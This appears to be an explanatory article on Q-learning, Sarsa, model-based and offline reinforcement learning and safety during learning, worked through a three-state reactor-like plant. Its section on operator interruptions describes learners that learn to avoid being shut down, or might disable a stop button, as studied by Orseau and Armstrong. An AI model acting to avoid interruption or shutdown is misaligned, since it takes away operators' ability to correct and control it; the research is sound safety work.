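# Q-learning, model-based reinforcement learning and safety during learning in safety-critical control

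## What do model-free and model-based methods learn, and what does safety during learning mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program takes an action, observes what follows and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many steps it learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Programs have learned backgammon, Go and Atari video games this way, and engineers now use the method to train robots to walk and drones to race.

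Control engineers call the physical system they control, such as a reactor, a robot arm or a cooling system, the plant. Trial and error is riskier on a plant than in a video game because an error can break the plant. Q-learning, the best-known model-free algorithm, learns how good each action is directly from what has happened. Model-based methods learn how the plant responds to actions, or start from equations that describe it, and use that knowledge to choose actions. Both families can learn online, on the running plant, or offline, from records, so choosing a family settles less of the safety question than it would if each could learn in only one way. People often say that model-free methods must learn online while model-based methods learn offline, but this describes Q-learning as textbooks first present it, not the two families in general.

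### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually write the learning problem down as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description that dates from the 1950s. It has these parts:

- A state s describes the condition of the plant at one moment, and an action a is something the controller can do in that state.
- The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that the plant moves to state s′ after action a in state s.
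- The reward r(s, a, s′) is the number that the learner receives for that step.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A reward k steps away counts for γ to the power k of its face value.

A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that picks an action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. A transition is a record of one step, consisting of the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

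A state is "Markov" if it contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A temperature reading alone may not be Markov, since it doesn't show whether a reactor at 300 degrees is heating up or cooling down. Adding the rate of change to the state may fix this.

Control engineers are more used to an equation that gives the next state as a function of the current state, the control input and a disturbance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, treats this equation and the transition probabilities as equivalent descriptions. The equation and its random disturbances together determine the probabilities.

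### An example plant

A simple example is a plant with three states: Normal, Hot and Tripped. In Normal and Hot, the controller chooses between low and high power. The episode ends in Tripped, when the plant has shut down.

| State | Power | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low | Normal | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | High | Normal | 0.5 | 2 |
| Normal | High | Hot | 0.5 | 2 |
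| Hot | Low | Normal | 1 | 1 |
| Hot | High | Hot | 0.8 | 2 |
| Hot | High | Tripped | 0.2 | −100 |

High power gives twice the reward of low power. It does no direct harm in Normal, but in Hot it trips the plant one time in five. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trip ten steps away contributes about −35 to the value of the current decision, and a trip fifty steps away contributes about −0.5.

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

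The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted total reward from taking that action and then following a given policy. If the policy afterwards is the best one, the result is the optimal Q-value. Optimal Q-values satisfy an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman made popular in 1957, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

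The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its expected immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in whatever state comes next. Let V(s) stand for the largest Q-value in state s, and let V(Tripped) be zero. For the example plant the equation becomes:

- Low power, in Normal or in Hot: 1 + 0.9 × V(Normal)
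- High power in Normal: 2 + 0.45 × V(Normal) + 0.45 × V(Hot)
- High power in Hot: 0.8 × [2 + 0.9 × V(Hot)] + 0.2 × (−100)

If high power is best in Normal and low power is best in Hot, then V(Hot) = 1 + 0.9 × V(Normal). Substituting this into the line for high power in Normal gives V(Normal) = 2.45 / 0.145, or about 16.90, and the other values can be calculated from it.

| State | Q-value of low power | Q-value of high power |
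|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.21 | 16.90 |
| Hot | 16.21 | −6.73 |

The supposition was right, since no other choice does better in either state. The optimal policy uses high power until the plant gets hot, switches to low power for one step, then repeats, and it never trips the plant. Its value from Normal is 16.90, compared with 10 for a controller that always uses low power and about −50 for one that always uses high power.

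With thousands of states nobody solves the equations by hand. Value iteration turns the Bellman equation into a repeated calculation. It starts from any guess, say zero everywhere, puts the guess into the right-hand side and takes the result as the next guess:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = the largest value over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × Vₖ(s′) ]

On the example plant, the guesses for Normal and Hot go from 0 and 0 to 2 and 1, then to 3.35 and 2.80. After about 70 rounds, both are within roughly 0.01 of the exact answer. The chosen actions are correct from the first round.

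Every round of this calculation uses the numbers 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The right-hand side can't be evaluated without the transition probabilities, but an engineer who knows them can compute the best controller before switching the plant on.

### What each family estimates

An engineer with a new plant rarely knows in advance that the probability of a trip is 0.2. Suppose the records contain fifty steps at high power in Hot, nine of which ended in a trip. There are two ways to use these records.

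One way, the model-based one, is to estimate the missing probability as nine in fifty, or 0.18, and run value iteration as if that estimate were exact. With the rest of the table correct, the value of high power in Hot then comes out at about −4.4 instead of the correct −6.73, but it still leads to the right decision. The model is the estimate of how the next state depends on the current state and the action. Engineers call obtaining such an estimate from recorded inputs and responses system identification.

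A model-free learner estimates the Q-value directly, without estimating the probability of a trip. After each of the fifty steps, it moves its estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Each trip lowers the estimate, so the Q-value comes to reflect roughly how often trips occur.

Hester and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, make the same distinction. Model-free methods update their values directly from experience, while the model-based methods Hester and Stone describe learn a model from experience and update values by planning with it. A method that plans with equations from a physics textbook is also model-based, although it doesn't learn its model.

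Some model-free methods learn Q-values, some adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods do both. Among model-based methods, Schoellig and colleagues distinguish those that use the model to generate extra training data from those that use it to look ahead before each action. Looking ahead is close to model predictive control, a control engineering method in which the controller computes a short plan, carries out its first step and then plans again.

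What a method learns matters for safety because it determines what an engineer can check. A model of the example plant stores the trip probability as a separate entry, so an engineer can read it, question it or recompute the policy with a larger penalty. A Q-value of −6.73 combines reward and risk in one number, and the engineer cannot recover the trip probability of 0.2 from it.

The term "model-free" can also mislead when an algorithm trains in a simulator. A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward. That makes it a model of the plant, even if it returns only one sample at a time and doesn't output probabilities. Robotics teams commonly train a policy in simulation and then move it to the hardware. Even if the algorithm is model-free, the project relies on a model, because somebody had to build the simulator from knowledge of the machine,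 and the simulator's errors can carry over to the policy.

### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

Whether a method estimates a model is a separate question from where its data come from. The question about data has two parts that people often confuse.

Learning is online when the learner's own actions are applied to the plant while it learns, and offline when it learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions. Schoellig and colleagues use "online" more broadly, for any reinforcement learning in which the learner can query its environment, including a simulator. The narrower definition is more useful for safety because a crash in a simulator does no physical damage.

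Methods also differ in which policy's value they can learn from the data. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy that produced the data, while an off-policy method can learn the value of a different policy, typically the best one.

| | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Sarsa, an algorithm that learns Q-values for the policy it is currently following, experiments included | Estimating from a controller's own logs how much reward that controller earns |
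| Off-policy | Textbook Q-learning, which experiments on the plant while learning the values of the best policy | Q-learning run over logs that an older controller left behind |

All four entries are model-free, and two of them need no new action on the plant. Model-based methods vary in the same way. An engineer can fit a model to last year's logs without acting on the plant, or a controller can refit its model after every step while it runs. So whether a method is model-free or model-based does not determine whether it learns online or offline.

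On-policy and off-policy methods can also recommend different actions. Suppose a learner on the example plant experiments by picking its power level at random on a quarter of its steps. The off-policy values are those of the optimal policy, 16.90 for high power in Normal and 16.21 for low, however much the learner experiments. The on-policy values include the effect of the experiments, which lose a lot of reward in Hot. For the best policy that still experiments this much, high power in Normal is worth about 9.39 and low power about 9.68. An on-policy learner would therefore settle on low power and mostly stay out of Hot, though it would still trip the plant now and then.

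### Safety during learning

Safety-critical control is the control of plants whose failure can injure people, wreck equipment or damage the surroundings. Engineers specify limits for such a plant, for example a maximum temperature, and safety means staying within them. Safety differs from stability, which means that the plant settles at its operating point.

Schoellig and colleagues point out that a plant can satisfy every constraint and still be in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. Safety therefore depends on staying in the safe set, which contains the states from which some controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. In the example, both Normal and Hot are in the safe set because low power always brings the plant back to Normal.

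People who ask for "safe learning" may be asking for any of three things, and the differences between them are large.

They may want only a safe final controller. The optimal policy for the example plant qualifies because it never causes a trip, but the learner may have tripped the plant any number of times while learning it. Schoellig and colleagues, for example, train a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that stores its Q-values in a neural network, to swing up and balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. The trained policy succeeds. Performance during training is erratic and sometimes gets worse, partly because the learner keeps trying random actions, though this hardly matters when the cart is simulated.

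Or they may want few violations during learning. A team with a small drone and spare propellers can tolerate twenty crashes, but not two thousand. On the example plant, each step at high power in Hot has a 20% chance of causing a trip, so ten such steps, with a restart after any trip, have an 89% chance of causing at least one.

The strictest requirement is no violations at all, which is the natural one for a reactor. On the example plant, it means the learner may never try high power in Hot, even once, so its own transitions can never reveal the 0.2 transition probability. The warning has to come from physics, an engineer's rule, or the records of a similar plant that did trip.

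A hard limit must hold at every step, for every disturbance the designer has allowed for. It may still be violated if a disturbance occurs that the designer left out.

A weaker requirement is that the limits hold with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. This figure means little without a time span. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is about 63%.

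A limit on average cost is weaker still, and is common in reinforcement learning. The designer assigns a cost to undesirable events and requires the expected total cost, or the long-run average, to stay within a budget. A Markov decision process with such a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process. The example plant spends a third of its steps in Hot under its optimal policy. Suppose that heat wears out a seal and the owner will accept only a fifth. The controller can meet this limit by choosing high power at random in half of its Normal steps and low power in all other steps. The limit still allows an afternoon in which the plant is Hot every other step. If the guarantee covers only the finished policy, it does not protect the plant during learning.

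Other rewards can outweigh a large penalty, such as the −100 in the example, so the penalty is not a limit of any kind. If high power in Hot gave a reward of 31 instead of 2 whenever the plant did not trip, the optimal policy would be to run the plant hot until it tripped, even though the penalty would still be −100.

In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues state that model-free reinforcement learning has no intrinsic guarantees, while model-based reinforcement learning has several routes to safety, including filters that check each action before it reaches the plant. These routes are an advantage, but having a model does not by itself make learning safe. Control engineers have traditionally used models to prove that a plant will stay stable and within its limits, whereas Schoellig and colleagues report that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning mostly learn models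 to reduce the amount of data they need. A model learned for that purpose may greatly reduce the number of steps taken on the plant but leave the remaining steps unprotected.

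## How does Q-learning learn, and what must happen on the plant for it to do so?

Q-learning uses no model, so it learns about a plant only from transitions. It keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for each pair of state and action, four in all for the example plant, and changes one entry after each transition. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in his doctoral thesis at Cambridge in 1989. Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that the table converges to the optimal Q-values under certain conditions. One condition is that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which is a problem for anyone who has to protect a plant.

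### The update rule

Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and observes that the plant has moved to state s′. It then changes the entry for that pair:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry. All other entries stay as they were.

- The target is r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). It is an estimate of the action's worth from this one step: the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state according to the current table.
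- The maximum is the one in the Bellman equation. The learner doesn't have to take the best next action itself. It may do something else entirely, and the target stays the same, which is why Q-learning is off-policy.
- The temporal-difference error is the whole bracket, the target minus the old entry. It is positive if the step went better than the table predicted and negative if it went worse.
- The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that error that the update corrects. At 0 the table never changes, and at 1 the target simply replaces the old entry.

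Watkins and Dayan write the same rule as a weighted average, with weight 1 − α on the old entry and α on the target.

### The first updates on the example plant

Every entry in the example plant's table starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the discount factor is still 0.9. The plant is in the Hot state.

| What happens in Hot | Target | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| High power, plant stays Hot, reward 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
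| Low power, plant returns to Normal, reward 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| On a later visit: high power, plant trips, reward −100 | −100 | 1.0 | −49.5 |

After the first two updates, the dangerous action, high power, has the higher value in Hot. This makes it the greedy action, meaning the one with the highest value in the table. Four first tries in five give this result. A learner that always took the greedy action would use high power the next time the plant got hot, and would keep using it until the plant tripped. Each step without a trip raises the value further, to 1.95 after the second and about 8 after the tenth. If the plant never tripped, the value would climb towards 20, which is correct for a plant that can run hot for ever.

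The trip lowers the entry to −49.5. This is a much worse estimate of the correct value, −6.73, than 1.0 was, but it leads to the right decision.

Until the first trip, the table is identical to the one the same steps would have produced on a plant with no hazard, so inspecting it cannot reveal the −100. The method works from any starting table, so an engineer who already knows about the hazard can enter a low starting value by hand, but that value comes from the engineer's knowledge and not from learning.

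Q-learning is also slow to lower the entries for earlier decisions that led to a trip. The trip changed only the entry for high power in Hot, and entries for earlier decisions change only when the plant passes through those states again. If the car can no longer stop before the wall after the first of the ten steps that end in the crash, the first crash lowers only the entry for the tenth step. A learner that updates one step at a time needs at least ten crashes before the entry for the first step falls. Replaying stored transitions can reduce this number.

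### Why one observed next state is enough

Value iteration needed the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but the Q-learning update does not. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, explain that the plant moves to each next state with that state's true probability, so over many steps the updates weight each next state by its probability.

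If all the other entries are already correct, the target for high power in Hot is 16.59 when the plant stays hot and −100 when it trips. Neither is close to the correct value of −6.73, but their average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.8 × 16.59 + 0.2 × (−100) = −6.73. The target is therefore an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is correct on average.

This works because the table stores values of actions, not just values of states. The Bellman equation for Q-values takes the maximum over actions in each possible next state, then averages over next states, so one observed next state gives one term of that average. The equation for state values instead averages the outcomes of each action before taking the maximum, which the learner can't do from one outcome of one action. Jaakkola and colleagues therefore describe Q-learning as a stochastic form of value iteration.

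### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges to its optimal Q-value with probability 1, provided that the following hold:

- The plant has finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair. Watkins had already shown in the thesis that other representations may fail to converge correctly.
- The rewards are bounded.
- For each pair, the learning rates used on successive visits add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

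The last condition is that the learning rate must shrink, but not too fast. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit to a pair satisfies it because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, while the squares add up to about 1.64. With this rate, each entry is the average of all the targets so far. A constant rate of 0.5 fails because the squares add up to infinity. Half of each entry then comes from the latest step, so even after a million visits, one more trip would lower the entry for high power in Hot by about fifty. A rate of 1/n² fails because the rates add up to a finite total, so the corrections can be too small for the entry to ever reach the right value.

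Because the learning rates for each pair of state and action must sum to infinity, the learner must also visit every pair infinitely often, as Regehr and Ayoub (2021) explain in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*. No learning rate exceeds 1, so finitely many visits would give a finite sum. On the example plant, one of these pairs is high power in the Hot state.

Watkins and Dayan concede that this condition may look strong, but reply that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. Their reply is fair for the learner they consider, which starts with no knowledge of the probabilities, but an engineer who has read the reactor's manual already has some.

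In practice, a decent table needs only finitely many visits, but a hundred visits to the entry for high power in Hot cause about twenty trips. The theorem applies only to the final table and doesn't account for these trips or the condition of the plant.

The theorem also doesn't require each transition to start where the last one ended. The learner needs the transitions, but the proof doesn't depend on who or what was running the plant. This makes it possible to learn from records.

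*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves this result in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof covers finite plants and a fixed policy for choosing actions. It lets the learning rate depend on elapsed time rather than on a count of visits to each state-action pair, which is closer to how practitioners run the algorithm.

### Why the proof works

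Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each transition has its own card, which also records the learning rate used for it. The cards form a stack in order, with the newest on top and a card holding the starting values at the bottom.

To play an action in a state, the player goes down from the top of the deck to the first card that records that action in that state, then flips a biased coin that comes up heads with probability equal to the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state it records, and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for the next match. If the player reaches the bottom card, they collect the starting value for that state and action, and the game ends.

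The game is itself a Markov decision process, so it has optimal Q-values. The first half of the proof shows that these are exactly the entries in the Q-learning table. We can check this with the example plant's three cards. Suppose the deck holds only the first card and the player chooses high power in Hot. Heads gives a reward of 2 and nothing afterwards, and tails gives the starting value of 0. Each happens half the time, so the average is 1.0. Once the trip card is on top, heads gives −100, and tails leads past the low-power card, which doesn't match, to the first card, where the game is worth 1.0. The average is then −49.5, and both averages match the table.

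The second half shows that the game comes to resemble the plant as the deck grows. With many cards for each pair, and learning rates that satisfy the two sums, the game's transition probabilities and average rewards approach the plant's. The bottom card becomes so many steps away that discounting makes its effect negligible. The game's optimal values therefore approach the plant's, and so does the table, because it always equals the game's optimal values.

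The deck is in effect a model of the plant, though the algorithm never writes it down. Its accuracy depends on what the cards record. If no card records a trip, no trip can occur in the game, and the table is optimal for a plant that doesn't trip.

Jaakkola and colleagues prove the theorem differently. They show that the target of an update, averaged over the possible next states, is wrong by at most the discount factor γ times the largest error in the current table. If γ is 0.9 and the table's values are wrong by at most 10, the average targets are wrong by at most 9. The shrinking learning rates average out the randomness of the individual steps.

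### Exploration

A learner that always takes the greedy action can miss the optimal policy. Suppose it starts in Normal with a table of zeros and happens to try low power first. That entry rises to 0.5 while the entry for high power stays at 0, so the learner keeps picking low power. The low-power entry climbs to 10, the correct value of always using low power, and the learner never finds the optimal policy, which is worth 16.90.

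The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration. With probability ε the learner picks at random from all available actions, and otherwise it takes the greedy one. With two actions and ε at 0.1, it takes the greedy action on 95% of steps and the other on 5%.

This exploration continues even after the learner has nothing left to learn. If ε stays at 0.1, the example plant's learner will still use high power on 5% of its visits to Hot, even with a perfect table that gives this action a very low value. A fifth of those uses trip the plant. The plant spends about a third of its steps in Hot, so if it restarts in Normal after each trip, it will trip about once every 300 steps.

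The obvious improvement is to reduce ε over time. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) give a schedule that still satisfies the theorem, setting ε to c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is a constant below 1. With c at 0.9, the learner makes about seven random choices in its first thousand visits to a state and about thirteen in its first million. The plant therefore undergoes far fewer random actions, though they never stop completely. However, the learner adapts more and more slowly, which matters if the plant wears or its fuel changes.

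Another scheme, Boltzmann exploration, picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value times a constant, so it tries bad actions less often than mediocre ones. With the constant at 0.1, a learner whose Q-values in Hot are −49.5 for high power and 0.5 for the other action uses high power less than 1% of the time. Before the trip, when those values were 1.0 and 0.5, it would have used high power 51% of the time. The scheme therefore steers the learner away from a hazard only after the learner has encountered it.

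### Sarsa and the cliff

The Q-learning target leaves out the reward lost through exploration. Rummery and Niranjan introduced Sarsa, the on-policy alternative, in 1994 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). It is named after the five items each update uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action.

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action that the learner takes next, random or not. Suppose the entries in Hot are 0.5 for low power and −49.5 for high power. The plant moves from Normal to Hot at high power, with a reward of 2, and the learner's next action is high power, chosen at random. The Q-learning target for high power in Normal is 2 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 2.45. The Sarsa target is 2 + 0.9 × (−49.5), or −42.55. The Sarsa target is lower because it uses the value of the random action that the learner took in Hot.

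The standard comparison of the two algorithms is cliff walking, from Sutton and Barto's textbook. A learner must cross a grid of four rows and twelve columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The squares between the two corners are a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and both algorithms explore with ε = 0.1.

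Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs 13 steps along the edge of the cliff. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Over 500 episodes, Sarsa's total reward levels off at around −25 per episode and Q-learning's at around −50, so Q-learning does worse while it is learning, even though its final route is better.

The gap comes from the random steps. The edge route has eleven squares, including the start, from which one wrong move lands in the cliff. A random step occurs with probability 0.1 and goes in one of four directions, so the chance of that move is 0.1 × 1/4, or 2.5%, on each square. About a quarter of all attempts therefore end in a fall. Q-learning's off-policy values do not account for these falls. With exploration switched off, Q-learning's route earns −13 every time, the highest return possible.

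*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports similar simulations. Q-learning's reward falls as ε rises from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.2. At ε = 0.3, the Q-learning agent still walks along the edge, while the Sarsa agent stays away from it.

Singh and colleagues make the same case for on-policy learning, using the example of a robot in a dangerous environment. Sarsa's caution is an advantage, but it has limits that the cliff example does not show.

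Sarsa's table, like Q-learning's, starts with no information about hazards, so Sarsa has to fall off the cliff to learn that the cliff is there.

Sarsa's caution also depends on how much it explores. On the example plant, with random choices on a quarter of the steps, the on-policy values favoured low power in Normal. With ε at 0.1 they favour high power, by 13.25 to 12.91, because the extra reward outweighs the trips. Sarsa would then settle on the same greedy actions as Q-learning and trip the plant just as often, about once every 300 steps. If ε shrinks towards zero, both algorithms end up with the same policy.

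### Maximisation bias

The maximum in the Q-learning target causes a further problem, called maximisation bias, because it tends to pick out estimates that are too high, even when each estimate is right on average. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance, the larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so its average is 0.5. With ten such actions, the average is 0.998.

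Sutton and Barto give an example of this too. From state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, where there are many actions, each ending the episode with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 1, so going left is always a mistake. But some action in B will usually have had lucky rewards, which makes B look valuable. A learner with the right values and ε at 0.1 would go left 5% of the time. In their runs, Q-learning at first goes left far more often than right, and even in the long run it goes left in about 10% of episodes.

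For a simple problem of this type with normally distributed rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that there is a minimum overestimation under every exploration method that explores enough, so the bias doesn't come from a poor choice of method. The minimum grows with the variance of the rewards and the number of actions.

*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate bounds on overestimates and underestimates. The bound on overestimates can shrink more slowly because the maximum passes them on to earlier states. Lee notes that a slower bound doesn't prove slower learning on any particular run, but also constructs examples in which overestimates do last longer.

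Double Q-learning is the standard correction. It keeps two tables and flips a coin at each step to decide which one to update. When it updates the first table, it uses the first table to choose the best next action and the second to say what that action is worth:

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × Q₂(s′, the best action in s′ according to Q₁) − Q₁(s, a) ]

An action overestimated by chance in one table is probably not overestimated as much in the other. In the example with two worthless actions and independent errors, the average drops from 0.5 to 0. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the method converges under the same standard conditions as Q-learning. Sutton and Barto found that it removed nearly all of the harm in their example. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reran that example and found that a small bias remained,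 as the learner still went left slightly more than 5% of the time.

The maximum in Q-learning's update tends to overestimate the value of actions that have been lucky so far. This is a problem on a dangerous plant because those actions include hazardous ones that haven't yet caused an accident. Double Q-learning, which keeps two value tables, helps little if the accident is rare. An action that trips the plant once in a thousand uses has a 90% chance of getting through its first hundred without a trip. In that case neither table contains any evidence of the hazard, so the second can't correct the first one's overestimate.

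### What operator interruptions teach the learner

A plant operator who sees trouble coming will step in, so the learner's training history includes these interventions. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), ask how this affects the policy it learns.

In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A robot that treats these shutdowns as part of its task has a reason to stay indoors. In a worse case, a robot might find a way to disable its stop button.

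Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy in which the learner follows the operator's rule instead of its own. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not.

If the operator forces an action in the next state, the Q-learning target doesn't change, because it uses the best next action regardless of which action is taken. The forced action only adds one more transition to learn from. Sarsa's target uses the forced action, so the values it learns include the effects of interruption.

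The proof for Sarsa uses two states and a discount factor of 0.5. One action keeps the learner in the first state and earns 0.9 per step, a discounted total of 1.8. The other leads to the second state and earns 1 per step, a total of 2 without interruptions, but there the operator may force an action that earns nothing. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second option is worth at most 1.75 to a learner that includes them in its estimates. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where it is not interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a slightly modified version, Safe-Sarsa, whose update uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

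Q-learning's proof still requires every action to be tried in every state infinitely often, which a perfectly reliable operator would prevent. So Orseau and Armstrong require the operator's interrupt button to fail sometimes. The chance of failure must fall slowly to zero. In one of their schedules, it is c/√n on the nth visit to a state, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 0.1, the button fails on one press in ten at the first visit and one in a hundred at the hundredth, which no reactor operator would accept.

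If the button always works, the table has an entry that is never updated. Suppose the operator of the example plant forces low power every time the plant is in Hot. The entry for high power in Hot then keeps its starting value. If that value was 0, the learner will end up preferring low power, which is correct, but only because of the starting value. If it was 20, high power will still be the greedy action when the operator leaves.

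Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the result from interruptions to any process that changes an action between the learner and the plant, including a safety filter. Q-learning does not adapt to these changes and converges to the policy that would be best if nothing changed its actions. Sarsa, an on-policy method, adapts to them if its update uses the action that the plant received, but not if its update draws the next action from its own policy. This corrects the usual explanation that off-policy methods ignore interventions and on-policy methods respond to them.

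Ignoring changes to its actions is not always desirable for an agent. Langlois and Everitt point out that damage to a robot's motors also changes its actions, and that a Q-learning robot will not learn to avoid that damage.

Their result also requires the log to record the action the plant actually received. Suppose the operator prevents every trip by turning the power down in Hot, but the log still lists the learner's choice, high power. The learner then credits high power with a reward of 1 and a safe return to Normal. Its table entry for high power in Hot approaches about 16.2, the value of low power, even though high power is dangerous there.

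## Can Q-learning learn from recorded data instead?

Q-learning can learn from recorded data, although the textbook version learns only online, using each transition once as it happens and then discarding it. The update is off-policy, so it doesn't matter who chose the actions, and an engineer can run Q-learning on last year's operating log without interacting with the plant. However, the log contains nothing about actions that nobody took, which causes most of the problems with learning from records.

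### Experience replay

The smallest change to the textbook algorithm is experience replay, in which the learner stores each transition in a buffer. Between its actions on the plant, it draws stored transitions at random and applies the update to them again. Deep Q-networks learn this way. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trace the technique to 1992 and note that most modern off-policy methods alternate between collecting data and training on the buffer. These methods are still online, because the learner's own actions keep filling the buffer.

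Replay lets Q-learning learn more from each accident. In the car example, one crash can be enough instead of ten, because replay can carry the penalty back to the first step. This works only if the buffer also holds the other actions available along the way. Otherwise, the maximum in the target picks an untried action whose entry still has its starting value, and the penalty goes no further.

### Replaying a fixed log

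Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning uses a fixed buffer of recorded data. The learner replays this data until the values in its Q-table settle, without acting on the plant.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the entries in the Q-table converge to the optimal Q-values of a model built by counting the transitions in the same log, if every recorded transition keeps coming up and the learning rate shrinks as the convergence theorem requires. In that model, the probability of each next state for a given state and action is its share of the recorded outcomes.

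We can see why from the fifty recorded steps at high power in Hot, nine of which ended in a trip. The counted model gave that action a Q-value of about −4.4. When a learner replays these steps, its target is 16.59 for the 41 that did not end in a trip and −100 for the nine that did. The average target is (41 × 16.59 − 9 × 100) / 50, which is also about −4.4.

Tabular model-free and model-based methods reach the same values and make the same mistakes when they learn from a fixed log. However, only the model estimated from counts stores the trip probability explicitly, so an engineer can check it.

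If an action is missing from the log, the counted model has no outcomes for it. Replay never updates its Q-value, which stays at its starting value. Fujimoto and colleagues handle this case by defining the model so that the untried action ends the episode, with the starting value as its reward.

### Fitted Q iteration

A table works only if the same states come up again and again. Temperatures and pressures vary continuously, so a log may never contain exactly the same state twice, and the learner needs a function that also gives values for states near the recorded ones. Fitted Q iteration finds such a function by repeated regression:

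1. Compute the target for every transition in the log, using the current Q-function.
2. Fit a new Q-function to all these targets, for instance with decision trees or a neural network.
3. Go back to the first step with the new function.

With a table, fitting means averaging the targets for each state-action pair, so each round is a round of value iteration on the model estimated from counts. If all values start at zero, the first round gives high power in Hot a value of (41 × 2 − 9 × 100) / 50, or −16.36, and later rounds raise it to about −4.4.

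*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of this loop as the basic recipe for offline learning and explains why it tends to fail when used unchanged.

### An action that nobody took

Suppose the operators of the example plant have never run high power in Hot. Their log is otherwise large, and half of its high-power steps in Normal lead to Hot, which matches the plant's true probability. Suppose also that every entry in the table starts at 50. In online learning, a high starting value is often used to make a learner try every action, since each try lowers the entry.

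When Q-learning uses only recorded data, the entry for high power in Hot stays at 50 because the data never include that action in that state. The maximum over actions in Hot picks this entry, so every recorded move from Normal to Hot has a target of 2 + 0.9 × 50, or 47. The value of Normal therefore satisfies V(Normal) = 2 + 0.45 × V(Normal) + 0.45 × 50, which gives 24.5 / 0.55, or about 44.5.

| Entry | Learned from the log | Correct value |
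|---|---|---|
| Normal, low power | 41.1 | 16.21 |
| Normal, high power | 44.5 | 16.90 |
| Hot, low power | 41.1 | 16.21 |
| Hot, high power | 50 | −6.73 |

The learned policy uses high power everywhere. Its return from Normal is 44.5 according to the table but about −50 on the plant. Capping the entries at 20, the highest possible return at 2 per step, would not help, because any starting value above 16.21 makes the untried action look best in Hot.

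An online learner would have made the same mistake and then corrected it. Fujimoto and colleagues note that when such a learner overvalues an unfamiliar action, it tries the action, and the new data lower the estimate. On the example plant, trying these actions causes trips. Offline learning avoids those trips, but it collects no new data to correct the estimate.

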